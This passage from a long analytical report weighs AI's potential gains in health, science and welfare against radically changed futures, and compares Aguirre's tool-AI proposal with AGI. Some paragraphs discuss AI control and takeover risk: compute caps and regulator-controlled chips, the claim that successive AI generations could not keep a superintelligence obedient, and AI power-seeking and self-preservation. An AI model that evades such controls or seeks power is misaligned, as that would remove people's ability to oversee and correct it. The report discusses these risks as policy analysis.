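For medicine, the most important reply is that GDP leaves out most of the value of a cure. If a retired woman survives cancer and lives another 12 years, GDP includes her treatment and her shopping but not the value of those extra years. A cheap cure could even lower GDP by replacing years of expensive care. Jones and Summers cite an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that longer lives have been worth more to Americans each year than the growth in everything they consumed. About 30% of US research spending goes to health, so a measure based on GDP misses much of the benefit that research is meant to produce. Erdil and Barnett's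 argument is a good guide to where AI's extra income would come from, but it is much less useful for predicting where extra years of life would come from.

### What AI had delivered by late 2026

Mathematics should be the easiest science to speed up, because a proof needs no patients or laboratory animals. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that the company's GPT-5 model had solved ten open problems. But according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

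The results a year later were much more significant. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-written proof about the equations that describe how fluids flow. It shows that a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. The question had been open for about 90 years and carries a $1 million prize. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on it for about 88 hours. Another 17 hours went into a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

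The announcement started a dispute over credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster said that OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before it was public, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's sessions had helped to improve its models. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on a related set of equations.

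In October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results. A day later it withdrew three because of a sign error and corrected 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a formal check in Lean. About 42% of the main results in the whole collection had such a check, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he wanted OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve.

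Even when a proof is written in Lean, someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and others have to understand the argument before they can build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a colleague who found one paper so unintelligible that he would have thrown it out as a journal editor. AI had made proofs much faster to produce, and checking and explaining them had become the slow part.

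AI had achieved much less in medicine. Its best-known success in biology was still AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape can help chemists design a drug, but the drug must still be tested on people. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate was zasocitinib, a psoriasis treatment with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is contested, because its developer combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Some earlier AI candidates had failed, including one in phase 1 and another in phase 2.

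This is weak evidence about whether Amodei is right, because work on the drugs now in late trials began with the AI of several years ago, and his forecast assumes far more capable systems. But the contrast with mathematics is what we would expect if trials take as long as they always have.

### Which discoveries would lead somewhere familiar?

Most of the discoveries Amodei expects would give people conditions that many others already have. The table sorts these discoveries by result, using this report's own groupings.

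| Expected result | Who already lives this way | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no deaths from infectious disease | Most people in rich countries | Familiar |
| Prevention of Alzheimer's and most cancer | People who never get them | Familiar |
| Cures for depression, addiction and schizophrenia | People without these illnesses | Familiar |
| Better focus and less everyday anxiety for everyone | Individuals, but no whole society | Borderline |
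| Embryo screening that prevents most genetic disease | Some families, but no whole society | Borderline |
| Full control over appearance and reproduction | Nobody | Radical |
| A lifespan of 150 years | Nobody | Radical |

Embryo screening is hard to classify. Its result, a healthy child, is familiar, but if most parents chose among embryos, the way families begin would change. One discovery can also lead to results in different groups. Better control over how cells develop might repair a damaged heart, and it might also keep a whole body young for centuries.

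Each result in the top three rows would be easy to recognise, but the pace could be unfamiliar, because people have never had to adjust to so many of them within ten years. Amodei suspects that the changes he describes are close to the limit of what a society can absorb without extreme turbulence. He also guesses that only about half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries in that time, so change would be slower where people need it most.

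### A cure that arrives ten years early

Suppose a disease kills a million people a year, and researchers without AI would need 20 years to cure it, with 12 years of laboratory work followed by 8 years of trials and approval. AI would have to cut the laboratory work to 2 years, a sixfold speed-up, for the cure to arrive in 10 years. Even instant laboratory work would save only 2 more years, because trials and approval would still take 8.

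The early cure would save everyone who would have died of the disease between year 10 and year 20. That is 10 million people if deaths stay constant, or about 7.5 million if they fall by 2% a year anyway, as cancer death rates have. If each of those 7.5 million people lives 12 more years, like the average Japanese man saved from cancer, they gain about 90 million years of life in total (own arithmetic).

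Slow adoption lowers this figure only modestly. If the cure takes ten years to reach everyone, whether it arrives early or late, the early rollout stays ten years ahead throughout and saves about 6.8 million people instead of 7.5 million. The loss is much greater if some patients never get the cure. If half never do, the number saved also halves (own arithmetic).

If AI brought a cancer cure ten years sooner, its contribution would be only those ten years, since the cure was coming anyway. At a discount rate of 3%, a benefit that continues at the same level forever loses about 26% of its value if it starts ten years later. Murphy and Topel estimate that a cancer cure would be worth $50 trillion, so having it ten years sooner would be worth about $13 trillion (own arithmetic). Nearly all of that gain would go to people who would otherwise have died during the wait, because those who fell ill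 later would have had the cure either way.

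## How much value would exist only in a radically different world?

The gains in income, health and science described so far would go to people on Earth, most of them alive now or born soon. Some philosophers think these gains are a tiny part of what an advanced civilisation could achieve. Others think they are most of it, or that nobody can meaningfully say. The disagreement is mainly about ethics, so better forecasts of what AI can do would not settle it.

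### Counting the people who could live

The argument that only a tiny share of AI's projected value is achievable without radical social change begins with Bostrom's estimate that the Virgo Supercluster could hold 10²³ biological humans, or run 10³⁸ simulated lives per century. For the simulated figure, Bostrom assumes that a planet-sized computer powered by a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ at most. Each of the supercluster's 10¹³ stars could then run 10²⁵ minds. By these estimates, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than 10¹³ biological lives, or about 10²⁹ simulated ones.

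These numbers matter most on the total view, which holds that a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, write that arguments from sheer numbers are quite strong if the world's value is a sum over individuals. Bostrom thinks his argument also works for people who care about relationships, character or beauty as well as happiness, as long as they don't value one good life less because many others exist.

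He adds that the argument can still hold if later benefits are discounted somewhat, but this seems true only at extremely low discount rates. At 3% a year, 10²³ people living 1,000 years from now would count for about as much as 15 billion people today (own arithmetic). Settling the supercluster would take far longer than 1,000 years, since it is over 100 million light years across.

Many of these lives could be quite familiar. Ten billion people per star is slightly more than Earth's present population, and each of those societies could in principle resemble a rich country today. This future is radical because there would be so many societies. If an AI could spread familiar societies to every star in the supercluster, someone who holds the total view would think that only the extra value of digital minds was missing. Digital minds would still multiply the total value by 10¹⁵ if a simulated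 life is worth as much as a biological one (own arithmetic), but would add nothing if simulated people have no experiences.

### Measuring a future with a gamble

Counting lives will not persuade anyone who rejects the total view. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use a measure that fits a wider range of moral views. Extinction scores 0, and the best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. Other futures are scored by comparing them with gambles between these two. A future scores 0.3 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5, and a "eutopia" if it scores at least 0.9.

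They then describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. No society has ever been like this, so on most views the utopia's score is an upper limit on what familiar gains alone could achieve.

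Most people would probably give a common-sense utopia a high score. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. The two philosophers' own intuition strongly favours the guarantee, which implies a score above 0.1, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that if humanity survives this century, we should expect a future less than 10% as good as the best feasible one.

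Their measure requires people to judge how good a gamble would be separately from whether anyone should take it. They accept that someone could hope the gamble happens and still think it wrong to stake everyone's lives on it. Probably few people can keep these judgements apart, so an intuitive score may partly reflect a reluctance to gamble with other people's lives.

### How a wonderful world could fall short

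Common-sense utopia could score badly simply because it is small. Its 100 billion people are one trillionth of Bostrom's 10²³ (own arithmetic). They would have little reason to notice the shortfall, because a larger population wouldn't make any of them happier.

The best size for a population also depends on the theory. On the total view, 10 trillion people at a welfare level of 5 are better than 100 billion people at a level of 90, because their total welfare is 50 trillion rather than 9 trillion. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive level. If that level is 10, the smaller population scores 8 trillion and the larger one minus 50 trillion (own arithmetic). On both views, though, a galaxy full of excellent lives would be better than common-sense utopia.

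Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about how people would treat digital minds. If people own them as they own software, the minds may have much worse lives than they could have had, and switching one off may amount to a death. If digital minds get the vote, they could soon outnumber human voters because their population grows faster. Anyone who thinks human values are distinctively important might then conclude that almost everything worthwhile had been lost.

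People with different theories of wellbeing could also disagree much more about a radically different world than about ours, as Alexander's argument about diverging outlooks suggests. Hedonists think wellbeing consists of good experiences, while others think it consists of getting what one wants, or that it also includes goods such as knowledge and friendship. All of them can support giving people money, education and health today. But an advanced civilisation could build minds that feel constant bliss without knowing or loving anything. A hedonist might consider a universe of such minds ideal and one full of friendship and achievement a tremendous waste, while someone who values friendship for its own sake would think the opposite.

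Settling space raises similar problems. If whoever arrives first can claim a star, a few people may end up controlling most of the universe. If everyone gets an equal share, many shares may go to people who waste them. Some environmentalists, and some people who care most about preventing suffering, might consider any large settlement a catastrophe and want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve.

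Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that there is often no safe option, though a society that stayed within familiar conditions could not mistreat digital minds or fill galaxies with the wrong kind of bliss. It would risk being too small, and it might keep its present flaws, such as farming tens of billions of animals a year, whose suffering they think may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Their examples show what might be lost by restricting change, but many are also reasons to restrict it until people know how to avoid these mistakes.

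### What one flaw can cost

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may come from multiplying several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, which would explain how a single mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1. If all five score 0.9, their product is 0.59. If one drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.07, although the average is still 0.74 (own arithmetic).

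They also consider what happens if each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand score 0.48 or more. About 1.5% of futures score at least half that, or 0.24 (own arithmetic).

This result depends on how much damage a single mistake can do. If no factor could fall below 0.5, about 14% of futures would reach half the value of the best one in a thousand, and the average future would be about a third as good as that one (own arithmetic). Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a life that goes well except for severe depression may be closer to a typical life than to the best lives. The comparison is persuasive, but it suggests that one flaw can remove much of a life's value rather than nearly all of it.

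### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if it implies that a mostly great future is very unlikely (say, below 1%) unless people try harder than they do now to bring about the best outcomes. On an "easygoing" view, a wide range of futures would be mostly great.

The total view is fussy because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. How people used those galaxies would also matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a few uses are probably far better than all the rest, and they cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second. The survey is thin evidence about what unknown kinds of mind could feel, but the argument from scale does not depend on it.

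Unlike a ceiling on the value of income, a ceiling on the value of the whole universe makes little difference. The universe is probably so large that humanity can barely change its total value, and a curve that levels off is almost straight over a short distance. Similarly, $2 is worth almost exactly twice as much to someone as $1, even if the value of income has a ceiling.

The ceiling matters more if it applies only to what humanity adds and is low enough for us to approach. The result then depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose x star systems' worth of good things adds 1 − 2⁻ˣ to total value, and x star systems' worth of bad things subtracts the same amount. Common-sense utopia, with one star system's worth of good things and nothing bad, would have a value of 0.5. A civilisation that filled 10²² star systems would gain almost exactly 1 from its good things. But it would lose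 0.5 if it used one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, and nearly all its value if it used one part in 10²¹ (own arithmetic, using a formula chosen for illustration).

Moorhouse and MacAskill count this view as fussy because a vast civilisation with almost nothing bad in it is a very narrow target. But the familiar share can still be large on a fussy view. In the example, common-sense utopia is still worth 0.5 whatever happens to larger civilisations, and anyone who accepts the formula has reason to prefer a small, good world to a huge, slightly flawed one. Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument shows that mostly great futures may be rare, but a particular modest future could still be one of them.

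The remaining option is to subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This produces an easygoing view, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible. On this view, if a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad ones, adding a common-sense utopia around one more star would turn a worthless future into a mostly great one. They also object to putting the ceiling on humanity's own contribution, because someone who does so may prefer one option even when another is at least as likely to reach every level of total value.

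These are real problems, but the total view has serious ones too. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that grew out of work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, lists several. On the total view, a billion galaxies of bliss are worse than a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering plus a large enough number of lives barely worth living. The total view also implies that the best use of resources would probably be to copy the most efficient happy mind endlessly.

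The draft paper *The Saturation View* proposes that each near-copy of an existing experience adds less value than the one before, so a good future needs variety. Its simplified version has nine kinds of experience, each of which can contribute at most 1 unit of value. If all familiar lives belonged to one kind, they could provide at most a ninth of the possible value (this report's arithmetic, ignoring any overlap between kinds). In his replies to readers, MacAskill writes that even a wide diversity of human-inspired lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if no AI or alien-like forms of life existed.

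That conclusion depends on how much of the space of possible experiences human lives cover. The draft leaves this largely to moral judgement, so someone could reasonably decide that human forms of love, curiosity and friendship cover most of the variety worth having. Familiar lives could then provide most of the value under the same formula.

### Views on which much less would be lost

On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. Bostrom explains that this excludes nearly everyone in the distant future, because almost any important decision changes when children are conceived, and so who is born, and those who are never born have lost nothing. Possible people in other galaxies then carry no weight. On the strict version of the view, ending poverty for people born in 2100 would also matter little.

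The familiar share could still be tiny, because people alive today might benefit from radical technology themselves. Bostrom argued in 2003 that it would be unwise to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our time below about 1%. If every year counts equally, a 1% chance of a billion good years is worth 10 million years, far more than the 17 years that catching up with the longest-lived countries and curing major diseases might add. But at a 3% discount rate, a 1% chance of an endless life adds only 0.15 years at present value, compared with 2.9 for those 17 years (own arithmetic). A person-affecting view therefore excludes the huge populations but doesn't settle how to value very long lives.

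Many conservative and religious people may see a radically different world as worse than the present one. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who describe these outlooks from outside, write that technological progress could continue to unravel traditional and spiritually enlightened ways of living. If so, restricting AI to familiar outcomes would prevent a loss. But people with these outlooks might also value the familiar gains less. A society in which everyone is rich, healthy and free could still have abandoned the true faith or stopped forming families, and some believers would consider that a catastrophe.

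People can think that human ways of life matter most without being religious. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (2026), Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view, which holds that a future run by AI successors might seem empty even if they reflected deeply and did nothing that people today would find offensive. He contrasts this with the "worthy successor" view, which holds that a great future has to differ radically from humanity today. Two people could agree on every fact about a future run by AI successors and still disagree about whether anything valuable remained in it.

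There may also be no settled standard for comparing these worlds. The familiar share is a fraction of the best feasible future's value, so it is undefined if that value is undefined. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only moral views on which any two prospects can be ranked, and they call this a very substantive assumption. The philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that many people are drawn to the view that populations of different sizes may be impossible to rank. On such a view, we cannot say either that a restriction would lose 99% of all possible value or that it would lose nothing.

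The table shows how much the familiar share changes with these choices (own arithmetic). The person-affecting rows cover health gains for people alive today. In the other rows, common-sense utopia counts as the familiar world, so their shares are high estimates.

| Moral view | Familiar share |
|---|---|
| Total view, counting simulated lives | 10⁻²⁷ |
| Total view, biological humans only | one trillionth |
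| Person-affecting view, every year counts equally, lives of 1,400 years | 1–2% |
| Near-copies add less, familiar lives are one kind in nine | at most 11% |
| Person-affecting view, 3% discount rate, lives of 1,400 years | 20–28% |
| Value levels off early | 80%, an illustrative figure from Moorhouse and MacAskill |
| Person-affecting view, nobody now alive can live much longer | nearly all |
| Radically different worlds are worse than familiar ones | all |
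| No common standard | undefined |

Moorhouse warns against reading a share of one trillionth as misery. Common-sense utopia would be far better than the present world, and all the joy in it would be real, however small its value compared with that of the best feasible future.

### Should the largest claims get the most weight?

Most people are unsure which of these views is right. One response is to discount the value of radical futures in proportion to one's doubt. This lowers the expected loss from a restriction, but only extreme doubt makes much difference. Suppose a radical future would be a trillion times as valuable as a familiar one if the total view is right, and worthless otherwise. Even with a 1-in-1,000 chance that the total view is right, the radical future would have a billion times the expected value of the familiar one (own arithmetic).

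Doubt matters much more if it extends to whether radical futures would be good at all. Someone who thinks such futures are equally likely to be extremely good or just as bad would expect to lose nothing on average by avoiding them.

The billionfold figure also assumes that value on the total view can be measured in the same units as value on other views. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this problem with three views, each given a one-third chance of being right. Common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view that puts no ceiling on value, and 0.8 on each of two views that do. If the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three views, the average score is 0.53. If that difference is 100 times as large on the view with no ceiling, the average falls to 0.016 (own arithmetic).

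They argue against equal stakes with an example from astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under equal stakes, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the weight of the view without limits in their ordinary decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been. That seems absurd, but giving views weight in proportion to their claimed stakes also has an absurd result, because even a very improbable view could decide everything if it claimed large enough stakes.

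The claim that a radically different world could hold far more value can also support caution. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a risky one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The risky option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The next table scores both options using their illustrative values and treating eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures (this report's arithmetic).

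| View | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on good or bad | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Limits on both | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Limit on good only | 0.77 | −999 |

The last figure is so low because the worst feasible future scores −10,000 when bad outcomes have no matching limit. If the three views are given equal stakes, the risky option is far worse than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill also try two other methods. Setting the stakes by how widely outcomes vary on each view narrowly favours the safe option, while comparing the views in pairs strongly favours the risky one. They think the fairest methods give views without limits more influence when every option is better than extinction. But radical change could produce outcomes worse than extinction, so moral uncertainty does not clearly favour radical change.

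People might avoid some of this conflict by dividing the universe. Moorhouse notes that some people would be satisfied if their own part of the universe went well and nothing repugnant happened elsewhere. On the total view, reserving our solar system for familiar life would sacrifice almost no value, but it would not satisfy anyone who objects to digital minds existing anywhere.

On the total view, waiting a century would also lose only about a ten-millionth of the total value by Bostrom's figures, provided the delay did not make humanity less likely to settle space at all (own arithmetic). A permanent restriction, by contrast, would commit us to one vision of the future, as would a universe of digital minds. MacAskill thinks committing to one vision now would be a great mistake, and advises acting as though we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures look like.

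## Can the familiar gains be had without the unfamiliar changes?

Someone who wants AI to cure cancer but doesn't want a world of digital minds may not be able to have one without the other. Familiar gains could bring unfamiliar changes in two ways. An AI good enough to find the cure might also be good enough to do most paid work, and many familiar gains could together produce a society unlike any people have lived in.

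### How the gains could come joined

Suppose a company builds an AI that can run a cancer research programme. It reads the literature, plans experiments, directs laboratory robots, keeps to a budget and writes the regulatory application. Insurers, law firms and factories need most of the same skills, so the company could sell them copies with little extra work. It would have a strong reason to do so, because selling only to laboratories would mean giving up about 95% of the US labour market (own arithmetic). Patients would get a familiar gain, but much of the workforce might need a new source of income.

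Familiar gains can also add up to unfamiliar changes. Curing just one of cancer, heart disease or stroke would leave people in conditions they recognise. But if the whole world caught up with the longest-lived countries and then cured all three, life expectancy would reach about 90, which no country has achieved. Higher incomes also tend to bring smaller families. If couples everywhere had 1.4 children on average, as in many rich countries now, and everyone lived to 90, about 41% of people would eventually be over 65 and 46% would be between 20 and 65. There would be nearly nine people of retirement age for every ten of working age (own arithmetic).

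No large country has ever been that old. The small families matter more than the cures, since 35% would still be over 65 if everyone died at 85. Rich countries with ageing populations now recruit nurses from younger countries, but this world would have no younger countries. People would probably have to work into their seventies or leave much of the care to machines.

### The case for tools

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre sets out a detailed plan for getting AI's benefits without the upheaval. He wants governments to stop companies from combining three properties in one system: autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them very well). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with all three at or above the level of the most capable people. Superintelligence goes far beyond that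 level.

He would prevent superintelligence by capping computing power, initially at 10²⁷ operations in total for any AI model and 10²⁰ operations a second while it runs. No system had reached the first cap when he wrote. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so governments could check compliance through those companies. The chips could also be designed to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission.

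For systems below the caps, he relies mainly on liability at first, with licensing to follow. Developers of systems with all three properties would have to pay for any harm, even if they had not been careless, and some executives could face criminal charges. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could qualify for milder rules.

Regulators would have to keep lowering the caps. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 every year. If that also held for the most capable systems, the caps would have to fall almost a hundredfold within five years to keep the same abilities out of reach (own arithmetic).

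He would build what he calls Tool AI instead of AGI. His examples include AlphaGo, which plays one board game better than any person, and general systems that answer questions but take no action. Engineers could also combine several limited systems into a more capable one whose workings people can follow. Any tool with some autonomy would need a guarantee, with a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it.

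Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little this way. He argues that better tools would let existing biologists and doctors achieve far more. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used only about one hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, a general language model. He admits that immortality and a cure for every disease would take longer, and calls this "a real cost".

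He is less confident about work. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, he expects that tools alone would probably still displace huge numbers of workers over several years, and governments would probably need to provide a basic income or a share of assets. But he cites research by Anton Korinek and others in which wages rise as machines take over parts of jobs and collapse only when machines take over too much. If that is right, stopping short of AGI would preserve most people's wages, though many would change jobs.

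Karl von Wendt makes a similar case in *We don't need AGI for an amazing future*. He points out that nearly all past technology was specialised, and that machines such as cars and helicopters, each suited to different tasks, have together made a world that would look magical to someone from the seventeenth century. He expects many narrow AIs, working with each other and with people, to cure most diseases and advance science. A program like AlphaFold doesn't need a model of the world that includes itself, so he thinks it would not start seeking power or trying to preserve itself.

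He also concedes that narrow AIs could never match everything an obedient superintelligence might do, and that building them all could cost more. He accepts that people could use them to make weapons, and that a network of them might start to behave like an AGI, or run so much of the economy that nobody understood how it worked any more. That last possibility is another way familiar gains could lead to an unfamiliar society.

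Keeping a useful tool narrow may be the hardest practical problem for both proposals. Aguirre's example is the self-driving car, which has a seemingly single task but needs broad knowledge of the world to be safe enough on real roads. He notes that pushing any one of his three properties very far tends to raise the other two. A medical tool could become broader in the same way. Predicting which patients will take a drug as prescribed requires some knowledge of their work, families and habits, and a tool with enough of that knowledge would be useful well beyond medicine.

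### The case that tools fall short

*The future will be weirder than that* argues that either AI progress slows down or superintelligence makes the future radically strange, because general AI replaces human labour and judgement instead of just speeding up technology. This is persuasive about unrestricted AGI, but less so against Aguirre, whose plan deliberately slows progress and who disputes how much people would lose by it.

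The economist Tobias Sytsma estimated part of that loss in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), which simulates economic growth from 2025 to 2045 a thousand times under different assumptions. In one scenario, AI is a tool that only assists people. In the other, AI agents can replace workers and researchers, and companies can add more agents by buying more computers. Growth averages 1.8% a year with no further AI, 2.0% with tools and 5.8% with agents. By 2045 the economy with agents is on average about 3.6 times as large as the one with tools, though some simulations with explosive growth raise that average. At the median growth rates, it would be only about 65% larger (own arithmetic).

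On these figures, even the familiar gains would come much later with tools than with agents. If all the world's growth went to people below today's average US income, raising them all to that level would take about 65 years at 2.0% growth and 23 years at 5.8% (own arithmetic). But the faster growth comes from agents that do people's jobs, so in this model it requires the change in work.

The figure for tools is low partly because Sytsma assumes that a tool makes each researcher 10% to 90% more productive, so the number of human researchers still limits progress. The weak-links formula implied a larger gain, of at least 2.2 times, from an AI that did only the reasoning tasks in medical research. Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe and that the transition to them has no major costs. His comparison is therefore more useful as an upper estimate of what agents could add than as a measure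 of what tools could do.

Bostrom doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then take time to reach most of the world. If death rates did change sharply around then, he thinks they would be more likely to rise, because the same systems could help people make bioweapons or destabilise politics.

The point about trials seems to count against superintelligence too, since its drugs would also need testing. Yet in Bostrom's models, death rates fall as soon as it launches successfully. He could argue, as Amodei does, that very effective drugs need only short trials. But a strong medical tool might find some of those drugs too.

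Critics of Bostrom's paper say it assumes a false choice between superintelligence and stagnation. They think people could get major benefits from AI without building any system as autonomous and general as an AGI. Those benefits could include better judgement and cooperation, which would make people less likely to take a reckless gamble on superintelligence.

The criticism fits his simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left without it and 1,400 with it if they survive the launch, so launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If tools could provide the 17 extra years expected from catching up and cures, the highest acceptable risk would fall only to 96%. With a 3% discount rate, it would fall from 44% to 35% (own arithmetic, assuming a constant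 yearly risk of death). The false choice therefore matters much more to people who discount the distant future.

Later in the paper, Bostrom considers an alternative in which people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years for a safer superintelligence would then mean fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now, because five years at the present death rate and 45 at a tenth of it are equivalent to 9.5 years at the present rate (own arithmetic). He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. So he and his critics agree that early medical progress would be a reason to wait, and disagree mainly about whether tools can achieve it soon.

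### What kind of AI produced recent results?

The results of 2025 and 2026 give some evidence on that question. *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a journal article on AI in research, sorts AI systems into specialised AI, assistants, agents and hybrids of these. The table covers six notable results or candidates, several of them from Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*.

| Result | Kind of system | What people did |
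|---|---|---|
| Aardvark Weather, which runs a whole forecast from start to finish | Specialised | Designed it and supplied the data |
| GPN-Star, a leading model of genomes | Specialised | Designed it and supplied the data |
| Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug awaiting approval | Specialised software, including physics simulation | Developed the drug and ran the trials |
| Google's AI Co-Scientist, with ideas validated in three areas of biomedicine | General assistant that uses separate tools | Set the goals and tested the ideas |
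| AI Scientist-v2, which wrote a paper that a workshop accepted | General agent | Built the system and reviewed the paper |
| The Navier–Stokes proof | Up to 10,000 agents, probably general | Chose the problem and had worked on related ones |

Specialised systems did best where researchers had plenty of data and a clear quantity to predict. GPN-Star, for example, has 200 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and outperformed a genomics model with 40 billion. This supports the case for Aguirre's caps, because it suggests that some of the best work in biology needs relatively little computing. But the larger model is also specialised, so the comparison doesn't show that a small specialised model can beat a general AI.

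In physics, Stanford HAI reports that GPhyT, a model trained on simulations of many kinds of physical system, performed up to 29 times better than more specialised models. It also handled problems outside its training data. GPhyT is still a tool by Aguirre's standards, since it only does physics, but it shows that the most useful level of specialisation varies between fields.

In a direct test, the company Rad AI compared its program for writing radiologists' conclusions with a generic language model. Diagnostics World News (2026) reports that radiologists preferred the specialised program. This is weak evidence, because the company's chief medical information officer co-wrote the study.

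General systems contributed more when the work involved reading widely and forming ideas, but even then they often relied on specialised software. *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* describes two assistants, one of them Google's, that call on separate tools to look for new uses for existing drugs. Most of their ideas were simple proposals that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. The developers did not intend the assistants to replace scientists. Such assistants could fit within Aguirre's plan if people kept choosing the questions and doing the experiments.

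General agents were still poor at complete research projects in 2025. The best scored 38.8% on PaperArena, a test of research tasks, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%. The agents behind the Navier–Stokes proof a year later were clearly much stronger, at least in mathematics, and nobody has shown that a narrow tool could have done the same. This supports the view that some hard problems need general ability. But solving a problem in mathematics is not a familiar gain in itself, and in medicine, tools and hybrids have the better record so far.

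Stanford HAI describes a persistent gap between what both kinds of AI system can propose and what scientists can afford to test. While that gap remains, replacing a good tool with an AGI might bring cures only slightly sooner.

Tools may also be better suited to familiar gains than to radical ones. According to Stanford HAI, the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data. A tool that learns from past cases can use hospital records of millions of cancer patients. It would have much less to go on in trying to stop ageing, because there is no data on people who have done so, although it could still help with the underlying biology.

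### Limiting what AI can do and limiting what it brings about

Aguirre's plan limits what an AI can do, while outcome conservatism limits only its results. Either limit can be met without the other. Von Wendt suggests that specialised technology could help people prolong their lives and spread through the galaxy, and both could take them far outside familiar conditions. A superintelligence, however, could be used solely to fight malaria.

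The cancer company shows how a limit on results could work. Suppose the law let the company sell treatments designed by its AI, but no other kind of AI work. At worst, the AI would replace the country's researchers. Accountants and lawyers would keep their jobs because of the law, even though the AI could do their work. Whether cures come with mass unemployment therefore depends on what governments allow companies to sell. The law would still be hard to maintain, because the company would stand to gain the other 95% of the market if it changed, and rival countries might not pass one at all.

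Aguirre would object that nobody could make a superintelligence follow such a rule. AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help control the next, and he compares this hope to a fern that persuades a first-grader to look after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. Each step might seem to work, but General Motors would not end up doing what the fern wants.

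If he is right, limits on results would fail when an AI became powerful enough to need them, and only limits on ability would work. If engineers can make a very capable AI reliably obedient, limits on ability would delay cures that people could have had safely. Aguirre thinks that even obedient AI could give a few companies or governments far too much power. Limits on ability are also easier to check, because an inspector can count chips, while enforcing a limit on results requires predicting where a discovery will lead.

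Limits on AI's abilities do little to stop familiar gains from adding up, because a series of modest tools could cure one disease after another. Limits on results could apply to the combined effect, but they would then have to block some gains that are harmless on their own. If cures for cancer and heart disease had already strained pensions, an AI that had to keep society familiar might withhold a cure for stroke. Few people would accept that, and raising the retirement age would be a much better way to relieve the strain.

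## How reliable are valuations of conditions nobody has lived in?

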